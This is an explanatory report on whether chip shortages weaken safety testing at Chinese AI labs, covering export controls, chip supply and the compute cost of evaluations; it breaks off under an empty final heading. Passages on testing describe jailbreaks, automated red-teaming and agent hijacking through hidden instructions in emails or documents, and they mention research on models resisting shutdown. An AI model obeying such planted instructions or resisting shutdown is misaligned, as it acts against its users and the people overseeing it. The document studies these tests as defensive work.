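# Compute scarcity and safety practice at Chinese frontier AI developers

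## The labs, the chip controls and the claim that scarcity weakens safety

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots and coding assistants. Most of the leading ones are American or Chinese. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips these models need, and Chinese developers now have fewer such chips than their American rivals. Some people in the Chinese industry argue that the shortage slows companies down and also leads them to spend less on testing their models for dangerous behaviour and guarding them against misuse. If they are right, a US security policy is making some of the world's most widely used AI models less safe.

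### The developers

Four companies are central to this question. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, alarmed investors so much that the American chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese AI developers. The Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays the Asia Society published after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026.

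Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud-computing arm, makes the Qwen models. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models and released Kimi K3 shortly before the Shanghai conference. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and state entities.

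Three other companies are useful for comparison. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao model closed. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, a visitor's account from spring 2026, describes ByteDance as the country's only closed frontier lab. Tencent is a technology conglomerate that builds its own models. MiniMax is a startup of the same generation as Moonshot and Z.ai.

Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have tighter compute limits and each focus on a single flagship model, while Alibaba can draw on its own cloud and maintain models in many sizes. If scarcity weakens safety work, the three startups should do less of it than Alibaba, other things being equal, so comparing them with Alibaba provides a rough test of the claim.

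### The chip controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, released the first controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. It added to them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply the chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the buyer's office or data centre is in another country. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS restated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026. In December 2024 the bureau issued a further rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In April 2025 Washington banned the H20, an Nvidia chip it had earlier cleared for China, according to *The Boarding*, in the newsletter China AI Dispatch.

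The United States then loosened its policy on a more powerful chip, Nvidia's H200. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the country would allow its sale, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The bureau's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had presumed that they would deny such licences. They now judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, provided that shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States and that an independent American laboratory checks the chips before export.

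US permission to sell Nvidia's H200 to China has not guaranteed supply. Beijing also restricts imports of the chip because it wants its technology companies to use domestic processors. In November 2026, Nvidia told investors that it no longer ships licensed chips of that generation to China, as Financial Express reported in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The present shortage is therefore partly a result of China's own policy, not only Washington's.

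The latest measure concerns chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026) requires sellers to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, and it can apply to chips already in place if the data centre changes how it uses them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This could matter a great deal, since Graylin and colleagues found in July that Chinese labs still trained their frontier models largely on Nvidia hardware accessed through offshore partners.

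### Training, testing and safeguards

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, developers adjust the weights until the model produces useful text. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users. Training and inference both take compute, meaning the computing work and the chips that do it. Many Chinese models save compute by using only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

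An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might ask a model a fixed set of questions about nerve agents and count how many answers would help a poisoner. Red-teaming is less scripted, and testers try any means they can think of to make the model produce harmful output or take harmful actions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals.

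Developers can build model-level safeguards into the weights, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests. They can also add system-level safeguards, which run alongside the model while the developer serves it. These include account checks, monitoring for abuse, and guard classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that screen prompts and answers.

The distinction matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A downloaded copy still refuses the requests its developer trained it to refuse, though the user may be able to remove this behavior with further training. The developer's classifiers and account checks run on its own servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies.

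### What the proponents claim

Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis, wrote about the claim after his conversations at the Shanghai conference. He and his colleagues report that several Chinese interlocutors thought US compute restrictions can undermine safety by leaving labs with fewer resources for testing and evaluation. Several also argued that if safety were a genuine American priority, the United States would let Chinese labs have more compute, since labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners.

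Graylin is reporting conversations, and he names no speaker or company and describes no case of a lab dropping a particular test because it lacked chips. The people he met also had something to gain. Chinese contacts pressed most often for firms to be removed from US sanctions, export-control and risk lists, and they also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips. Anyone who wants more chips has reason to present them as a safety measure. The argument may still be correct, but it needs support from people with less at stake.

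American commentators have drawn the opposite lesson from the same shortage. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, treats Chinese researchers' complaints as evidence that the controls work and recommends strengthening them to keep the United States ahead. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends the controls as a safety policy in themselves but, quoting the saying "your butt decides your head," admits that researchers in China have little reason to see them that way.

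Graylin's own findings also complicate the claim. He concluded that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Those rules mainly cover information security and politically sensitive content, so the labs give little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and hardly any to the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control. A lab that never planned to test whether its model helps with bioweapons would not necessarily start if it had more chips. Still, both of Graylin's observations could be true, because a company can treat safety as a duty to the regulator and also put fewer resources into it when chips are scarce.

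### Four links to check

The claim that compute scarcity weakens safety depends on four conditions. The lab must be short of compute. Some safety task must need the kind of compute the lab lacks. The lab must respond by cutting that task rather than something else. The resulting model must be measurably less safe than it would otherwise have been. If any of these conditions fails for a particular lab, scarcity does not explain that lab's safety record, however weak it is.

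The evidence is strongest for the shortage itself. Interconnects reported that a lack of Nvidia chips limits every lab's progress and that the labs would clearly buy more if they could. The journalists Lily Ottinger and Kai Williams, whom Uren quotes, heard the same complaint from nearly every researcher they met on a tour of Chinese labs in May 2026. In their account, though, the researchers wanted compute to train and run models and did not mention testing. The visitors' accounts are also probably not fully independent, since several of the writers travelled in groups.

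It is less clear that safety work needs the chips Chinese labs lack. The Asia Society's editors define compute scarcity as limited access to leading chips for training, inference and safety evaluation, which assumes that scarcity limits testing too. But evaluation is largely inference, since it consists mostly of running a finished model. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) gives as its best guess that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training. A lab could therefore lack the Nvidia chips for its next large training run and still be able to test its current model. However, labs also need inference chips to serve customers, so testing may displace paid service.

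Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumed that a programme of dangerous-capability tests would cost a large American lab $25 million, compared with a projected $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6. On those figures, testing adds at most 0.1 percent to the training bill. For a lab that spends a hundredth as much on training, the same $25 million would add between 3 and 10 percent, which is enough to notice. But lab employees consulted for the post placed most of the burden in complexity and personnel, so the money may go mostly to staff rather than compute.

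Almost no public evidence directly shows whether labs cut safety tests because they lack compute. A lab short of chips can train a smaller model, delay a release, turn users away or test less, and only testing less would support the claim that scarcity weakens safety. Good evidence would be an internal plan that included a test and a later plan that dropped it for lack of compute, or a lab that resumed testing once it obtained more chips. Legal requirements limit such cuts, because a company that skips a mandatory check risks not being allowed to launch. Scarcity would therefore mainly affect voluntary tests, if the company had planned to run any.

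*Nathan Goes to China* (2026), The Cognitive Revolution's podcast report on a two-week visit in July, finds that Chinese models and services have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American advantage. The other American developers do not face US chip controls, so if they also fall well short of the leaders, something other than export policy must explain at least their shortfall. Possible explanations include regulation, open release, a lack of specialists and the developers' own choices. Visitors to the Chinese labs noticed the role of choice in particular. In *Mandate of AI*, afraw describes researchers who were absorbed in the technology and did not see the fate of humanity as their business.

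### Spending, practice, disclosure and outcome

Arguments about lab safety often conflate spending, practice, disclosure and outcome. Spending is the chips, money and staff time that a company gives to safety. Practice is the tests it runs, the safeguards it builds, and whether a bad result can hold up a release. Disclosure is what it tells the public. Outcome is how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it, or when it acts on its own. The people in the Shanghai discussions were talking about spending and practice, while most of the available evidence concerns disclosure or outcome.

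DeepSeek's R1 shows how much a developer's disclosures can differ from its practice. The company published a technical report within two days of launch, and a later, peer-reviewed version came with a 12-page safety report. Someone who read only the first version could have concluded that DeepSeek had done no safety testing. The later version shows that it had, but publication alone does not establish whether the tests came before the release. Meinhardt and colleagues noted a section on safety evaluations in Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, but recorded only detailed benchmark results for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. On this one measure, DeepSeek and Moonshot disclosed more than Alibaba despite having less compute, and Z.ai disclosed no more than Alibaba. If the scarcity claim were right, we would expect Alibaba to have disclosed more than all three.

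Companies may publish little about safety for reasons other than a chip shortage. Several Chinese companies promised at the Seoul AI summit to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and never did. The Cognitive Revolution suggests that both companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own framework would be overstepping. This explanation leaves open how much testing the companies do in private.

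Outcome tests need the same care. An outside group that downloads open weights and attacks them on its own machines tests only the safeguards built into the model. It does not test the classifier or account monitoring that the developer runs on its own service, which is where Chinese regulation places the responsibility. A high jailbreak rate could mean that the developer ran no tests, ran them and released the model anyway, or relied on filters that a downloaded copy does not include.

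## How short of chips the labs are, and which work goes without

The fullest figures for a single Chinese lab come from a leaked record of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and his investors, which spread across the Chinese internet in July 2026. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Liang said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. He expected Huawei's lack of capacity to last at least three years and called the problem "currently basically unsolvable." Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, designs the country's leading AI chips, sold under the name Ascend.

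Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the record. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, noted that Bloomberg had not verified it and that DeepSeek did not immediately answer questions about it. But their sources said Liang suspended a second fundraising round partly because he was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. This makes it likely that the meeting took place, but it does not show that each number is accurate.

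Those figures seem to show that DeepSeek has 8 percent of the chips it needs, but they cover only Huawei's chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said in the same minutes that larger internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips." He buys from Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) puts DeepSeek's total at 20,000 GPUs, which is small by American standards. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total.

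### What Huawei can make

Transformer puts Huawei's expected capacity for 2026 at 750,000 chips for all Chinese AI companies together, while Epoch AI's study of Huawei's production estimates 1.5 million. The figures are compatible because the 750,000 covers only the 950PR, one of two versions of the 950. Epoch AI also counts about 430,000 of the older 910C chip and 320,000 of the 950DT, the other version of the 950.

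The number of chips overstates Huawei's position because each chip is weak. Epoch AI converted Huawei's output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips, first shipped in 2022, that could do the same computing work on paper. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million for Nvidia's output in the same year. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of US production. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), testimony to the US Senate, cites that estimate. Feith was arguing for tighter controls, but Epoch AI's separate calculation is not far from the figure he used.

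Liang's three-year forecast also fits Epoch AI's account of the bottleneck, which is high-bandwidth memory. AI chips need this memory to feed data to the processor quickly, and Chinese factories make little of it. Huawei has been using foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before US controls tightened in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

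Money would not solve DeepSeek's chip shortage. Its first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, according to an article that Sinocism (2026) translated. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs around $20,000. At that price, 200,000 chips would cost $4 billion, excluding buildings and power, so DeepSeek could probably afford the chips Liang wanted if Huawei could make them. It would be competing for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which all approached Huawei about new orders in April, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026).

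A later report would change this picture if it were true. *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, on the Russian technology site Megaobzor, claims that DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for serving. The site names no source, and the order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Training is short of one kind of chip, serving of another

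Huawei's chips are much more useful for serving a model than for training one. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported some progress by June, but found that Chinese chipmakers still struggled with training while doing well at inference. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reported in November that DeepSeek plans to make the Ascend 950 the core training hardware for its V5 model in 2027. Until it can train on Huawei's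 chips, DeepSeek needs Nvidia chips for its largest models.

Moonshot had enough compute to train one of the largest models in the world, but not enough to serve everyone who wanted to pay for it. It unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still planned to release the weights within days, which would let other companies serve the model on their own chips.

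DeepSeek has shown milder signs of the same problem. When it released V4 in April, it said that supply would stay tight until Huawei's new systems shipped in volume in the second half of the year, and that the price of the larger version, V4-Pro, could then fall significantly. A high price limits demand, much as closing sign-ups does. But DeepSeek was offering developers a 75 percent discount at the time, so the evidence is mixed. It has also put little effort into its consumer products, and ChinaTalk reports that it once considered dropping them.

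Alibaba looks better supplied. On the day DeepSeek released V4, Alibaba's cloud service offered the model to its customers at DeepSeek's prices, so it had enough computing capacity to serve a competitor's model as well as Qwen. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips. Yet Feith lists Alibaba's leaders among those who have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. Alibaba may have enough chips for its present business but not enough to grow.

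Very little is publicly known about Z.ai's computing resources. Transformer reported in July that the company had built a one-gigawatt data centre in China using only domestic chips. That would be a very large site, but we can't tell from the power capacity how many chips are running there, or whether Z.ai uses them to train models or to run them for users.

Safety testing mostly needs serving chips, so these shortages affect it differently. DeepSeek's shortage of training chips would delay its next model more directly than it would prevent tests of the current one. Moonshot's shortage came after launch, when pre-release tests should have been finished. A rush of customers is more likely to limit work that continues after release, such as repeat testing and screening of live traffic.

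### Why linking weak chips helps training more than serving

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by joining many of them together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips into one system, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72. In an Asia Society report, Graylin and his colleagues judge this an expensive but workable way to train models faster and a much less effective way to cut the cost of serving them.

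A training run is one job with a fixed amount of work, W. If n chips each work at speed s, and keep a share e of that speed once they have to wait for one another's data, the run takes

time = W / (n × s × e).

Doubling the number of chips roughly halves the time if e does not fall much. A lab with enough weak chips, power and money can finish the same run as a lab with fewer but stronger chips.

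The cost of serving is an average over a great many tokens. Suppose each chip costs c dollars an hour to own and power and produces t tokens an hour, and the equipment that links the chips costs L dollars an hour. Then

cost per token = (n × c + L) / (n × t × e).

If linking chips cost nothing and wasted no time, the cost per token would be c / t for any number of chips, because twice as many chips would serve twice as many customers at twice the expense. In practice the links cost money and waste some time, so the cost per token tends to be higher.

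Linking chips can still help to serve models that use only part of their weights for each token, because a large system can spread the model's parts over many chips so that each chip holds and runs fewer of them. Epoch AI considers the gain plausible but found too little evidence from working systems to conclude that it makes up for the weaker chips. Data sent between distant chips in a SuperPoD can also be delayed in shared parts of the network, which is a problem for training as well.

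The size of the cost disadvantage depends on the work. Reading a prompt mostly takes arithmetic, and at Epoch AI's assumed prices an Nvidia B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT. Writing the answer mostly depends on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, and the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. But the 950PR, which Huawei designed for reading prompts and which makes up half of its expected output for the year, has much slower memory than the 950DT.

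### Rented, smuggled and licensed chips

Chinese labs have worked around the shortage partly by using Nvidia chips outside China. A gap in the US rules long let them rent these chips, and Feith complained in June that Washington had acknowledged the gap for years without closing it. He also described a second gap, which opened in May 2025 when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on chip exports without formally replacing it. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could then apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, until the Commerce Department issued guidance on 31 May 2026. The rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 could now close the rental route too.

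Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi on Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. Smuggling was a crime, but remote access was largely unregulated at the time. Transformer reported in July that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese firms, including Moonshot, were using US chips to train AI.

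Smuggling in general is better documented, though its scale is very uncertain. Feith cites an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025, with a median of about 660,000. That median is a third of China's total compute and three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith connects neither the estimate nor the indictment to any of the four labs. The nearest thing to an admission is Liang's reported remark about "noncompliant chips" in the unconfirmed minutes.

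Licensed sales have added little to the labs' supply of chips. Feith testified that China had received no H200s as of April 2026, four months after President Trump approved their sale. Reuters reported that month that Washington and Beijing still disagreed about the conditions. Nvidia no longer ships the H200 to China.

### How the labs divide what they have

None of the four labs appears to publish how it divides its compute among training, serving, research and safety testing. Without that breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether the labs do less safety testing when they are short of chips.

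The leaked meeting gives some idea of DeepSeek's priorities. ChinaTalk reports that Liang intends to put the vast majority of the company's resources into finding the upper limits of machine intelligence. Researchers can spend about half their time on their own projects if compute is available. The dangers of highly advanced AI did not come up during the four-hour meeting.

Liang also described a known fault, hallucination, that DeepSeek had left alone for a reason other than its shortage of chips. In the unofficial translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he says that better post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, could solve hallucination, a model's habit of stating false things as fact. He says people had not put much effort into it, and it was not a priority. He adds that time, rather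 than money or chips, limits how quickly DeepSeek can expand its supply of high-quality training data. Hallucination is a different problem from misuse, though, and what Liang told investors is weak evidence of how DeepSeek runs its safety tests.

The term "chip-constrained" thus covers a company that cannot get enough domestic chips for training, one that had to turn subscribers away, and one that can serve a rival's model alongside its own. These differences complicate any comparison of the three startups with Alibaba. If labs cut testing because they need the chips to serve customers, Moonshot should face the most pressure to do so. DeepSeek's record would be weak evidence of whether this happens, since its clearest shortage is in training.

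| Lab | Chip access | Main bottleneck | Capital | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported fleet of 20,000 GPUs; 16,000 Ascend 950s from Huawei; some "noncompliant" chips | Chips for training; supply for serving also tight | More than 50 billion yuan raised; second round paused in July 2026 | Detailed, but mostly from an unconfirmed leak |
| Moonshot | Nvidia Blackwells, smuggled or used remotely in Thailand (alleged) | Serving | Fewer resources than the largest US developers; reportedly preparing a Hong Kong listing | Good for the subscription pause; an official's allegation for the chips |
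| Z.ai | One-gigawatt data centre with domestic chips (reported) | Unknown | Backing from Alibaba, Tencent and state entities | Poor: a single line in Transformer |
| Alibaba | Its own cloud and chip designs; has sought more chips from Huawei | Chips for growth; split between training and serving unknown | Funds of a large technology group | Fair: press reports and executives' statements, but no chip count |

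## What testing a model before release costs in compute

A chip shortage can directly limit only the safety work that runs on chips. Some of that work takes minutes, and some could use any amount of compute. Other safety work mostly takes experts' time.

### What each kind of safety work uses

Tests that consist of lists of questions use the least compute. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test that gives a model 30 requests for help with hacking, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Even if the testers tried every jailbreak on every request, the model would answer 930 prompts. In a separate evaluation, CAISI (2026) recorded a list price of $3.48 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that price, generating 930 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about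 $6.50.

An agent test gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. One CAISI test has 41 tasks, each built on a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the model can send up to 300 messages per task. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also ran Kimi K3 ten times through a simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the limit applied to each attempt, the test could have used up to a billion tokens.

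Studies of agents on ordinary work show that the price of such tests varies widely. *BixBench3* (2026) found that the average cost of one computational biology task ranged from $0.35 to $129.14, depending on the model. A long forecasting simulation in *FutureSim* (2026) cost about $50 a run with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on accuracy and cost, spent an average of $13 per evaluation on its cheapest benchmark, but skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on another because of an expected cost of about $20,000. However, that decision was made by outside researchers paying an American company's rates.

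In automated red-teaming, a program writes an attack, tries it on the model and uses the result to look for a better one. Testers can always add more rounds, so there is no fixed limit on how much compute this uses. CAISI used this method to study agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document make an AI agent act against its user. It ran the search five times, for one malicious task and one delivery method. Its test of publicly known attacks covered four tasks and three delivery methods. Running the automated search on all twelve combinations would take roughly twelve times as much compute.

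Expert red-teaming needs very little compute. A biologist who reads 200 answers of 2,000 tokens in a day uses about $1.40 of output at DeepSeek's price, so nearly all the cost is the biologist's time. People and time also limit trials of whether a model helps novices. The organisers recruit people without specialist training, give some of them access to the model, and compare how well those with and without access carry out a task such as a laboratory procedure. Such a trial can last weeks but uses little compute.

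Safety training, which teaches a model when to refuse, needs chips that are good at training, and DeepSeek has found those chips the hardest to get. Developers may have to repeat a training run if the model still gives dangerous answers or starts refusing harmless questions.

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It can use almost any amount of compute, because researchers may train many versions of a model to compare their behavior. Other alignment work consists mostly of thinking. Anthropic has cautioned that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

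### A worked example

CAISI's published limits make it possible to estimate the cost of a substantial set of agent tests. Its cyber benchmark has 285 challenges with a budget of 1 million weighted tokens, and its version of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, has 489 tasks with a budget of 500,000. Taking each budget as a limit per task, the most that one pass through both can use is

285 × 1,000,000 + 489 × 500,000 = 529.5 million weighted tokens.

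These are tests of capability, but a test of dangerous behaviour in an agent would use compute in the same way.

If every weighted token cost as much as an output token, the pass would come to about $1,840 at DeepSeek's spring 2026 price. That is only a first approximation, because CAISI counts input at a discount:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

The discount matters because an agent usually re-reads the whole history of its work at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-finance tasks, about 97 percent of the tokens were input, or 33 input tokens for each one the model wrote. If 3 of those 33 are new and the rest are repeats, the 34 raw tokens count as only 2.35 weighted tokens (1 for the output, 0.69 for the new input and 0.66 for the repeated input). With that mix, 529.5 million weighted tokens correspond to about 7.7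 billion raw ones.

The bill depends on how often the server can reuse its earlier work on the repeated text, which is called caching. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for new input and $0.0145 for cached input. The pass would cost about $2,060 if the server cached all the repeats and about $13,700 if it cached none. In *BixBench3*, 96 percent of other models' input came from the cache, but only 40 percent did for GLM-5.2, which the researchers reached through several providers. At 40 percent, the pass would cost about $8,600.

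A comparison with training needs a count of arithmetic operations. Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes roughly 6. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so

training = 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

testing = 2 × 32 billion × 529.5 million ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

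Training therefore took about 88,000 times as much compute as running the tests once. If the model had to process all 7.7 billion raw tokens from scratch, the ratio would fall to about 6,000. The number of active parameters cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the numbers of training and testing tokens.

Both formulas are rough and leave out the extra work of relating each token to a long history, which matters for agents. When a model generates text, the chip also tends to sit idle waiting for data from memory, so testing takes more chip time than the number of operations alone would require.

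Running the tests repeatedly raises the total much further. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars with recent frontier models, and that a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. Fifty passes of the worked example with no caching would take about 0.8 percent of the arithmetic used to train Kimi K2. That is enough to appear in a compute budget, but a lab with the compute for the training run could still run the tests.

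Looking for rare behaviour also takes many runs. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing something that happens once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs. With good caching and 1 million weighted tokens per run, these would cost around $12,000 at DeepSeek's prices.

### How a lab rations its chips

Even cheap work competes with something else. A simple way to describe the choice is to ask what a task is worth to the company for each chip-hour it uses, meaning one chip running for one hour. The lab does the task if

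value of the task / chip-hours it needs > value of a chip-hour in its next-best use.

A safety task has to be worth more than the next-best use of the same chips. When chips are plentiful, that use may be a minor experiment, so the task doesn't need to be worth much. In a shortage, the lab has already dropped its minor experiments, so the task has to compete with serving paying customers or an important training run.

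Suppose the next-best use of a chip-hour is worth $3 in normal times and $12 in a shortage. The three tasks below are invented.

| Task | Chip-hours | Value to the lab | Value per chip-hour | Bar at $3 | Bar at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content test the law requires before launch | 2,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000 | Done | Done |
| Voluntary questions about biological weapons | 50 | $5,000 | $100 | Done | Done |
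| Open-ended research into why models resist shutdown | 400,000 | $2,000,000 | $5 | Done | Cut |

The lab values the required test and the research equally, but the research needs 200 times as many chip-hours. The lab would keep the required test because it cannot launch without it. It values the voluntary test much less, but dropping that test would free only 50 chip-hours. A lab that needed to reassign chips would take them from the research first, because the research uses nearly all the hours. It would probably keep the most promising experiments and drop the others.

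The values in the table measure only what each test is worth to the company. A test that prevents an attack mostly benefits people outside the company, so the company may count only the reputational damage or risk of a penalty that it would avoid. If it places no value on a test, the test won't be worth running to the company even when chips are plentiful, so the scarcity claim depends heavily on the labs' own priorities.

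*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a related choice. In the model, a lab divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. Moving chips from capability research to safety research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking the chips from customers causes no such delay. If customers stand to gain a great deal once the period of rapid progress is complete, the extra safety compute should come from them alone; otherwise, some should also come from capability research.

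In one of Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, and moving compute from customers to safety work early reduces it to 51 percent. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and do not measure any real lab. But they show that a lab can protect safety research in a shortage if it accepts worse service for its customers. Moonshot was already turning new subscribers away in July 2026, so it would have lost sales by making that choice.

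### Whether testing is too cheap for chips to matter

The worked example supports the objection that evaluation takes too little compute for a chip shortage to affect it. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and DeepSeek's list price just covers the cost of its chips, the $2,060 pass would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. That is three minutes on the 20,000 GPUs that one account of the leaked investor meeting attributed to DeepSeek. Fifty such passes would take two and a half hours.

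Chinese models are also often cheap to test. *CFAgentBench* ran its 40 tasks five times each on open-weight models for $0.78 to $2.98 per model, and estimated that the same number of tokens would cost about $57 with Claude Opus 4.8. The features that make a model cheap to serve also make it cheap to test, which offsets part of the compute shortage's effect on testing.

People at AI labs whom Astral Codex Ten consulted estimated that testing adds about 1 percent to the cost of training, ten times the post's own estimate, when delay, staff and complexity are included. If they are right, chips account for a small part of the cost of testing, although a shortage of chips can lengthen the delay.

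A test that needs 100 chips for two days takes 20 days if the safety team can get only 10. Extra chips do less to speed up a single agent run, because the agent has to finish each step before it starts the next. An agent that writes 3 million tokens at 50 a second needs almost 17 hours, plus the time its tools take. Developers who find a problem may have to retrain the model and run the tests again.

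Delaying a release can cost far more than the tokens used in testing. If a new model would bring in $1 million a day, a week's delay costs $7 million, while running the tests once costs a few thousand dollars. Developers outside China also face pressure to release quickly. Anthropic told prospective investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

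A lab in a hurry can run part of a test. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro on the 285 cyber challenges by running only some of them and estimating the rest with a statistical model. *EarlyEval* proposes stopping an agent's run once its likely result is clear, and finds that this saves many steps while largely preserving the models' success rates. Such shortcuts suit measures of average ability but are riskier in a search for rare dangerous behaviour, which might first appear in the part of the run that the testers skipped.

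A lack of chips would be a poor explanation for skipping question-and-answer tests or standard agent tests, which a lab of DeepSeek's size could run many times over. It would be a much more plausible explanation for gaps in safety training and alignment research, where a single project can need as many chips as a product team. Long automated red-teaming searches fall in between, depending on how many rounds the testers want.

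### What labs say they spend

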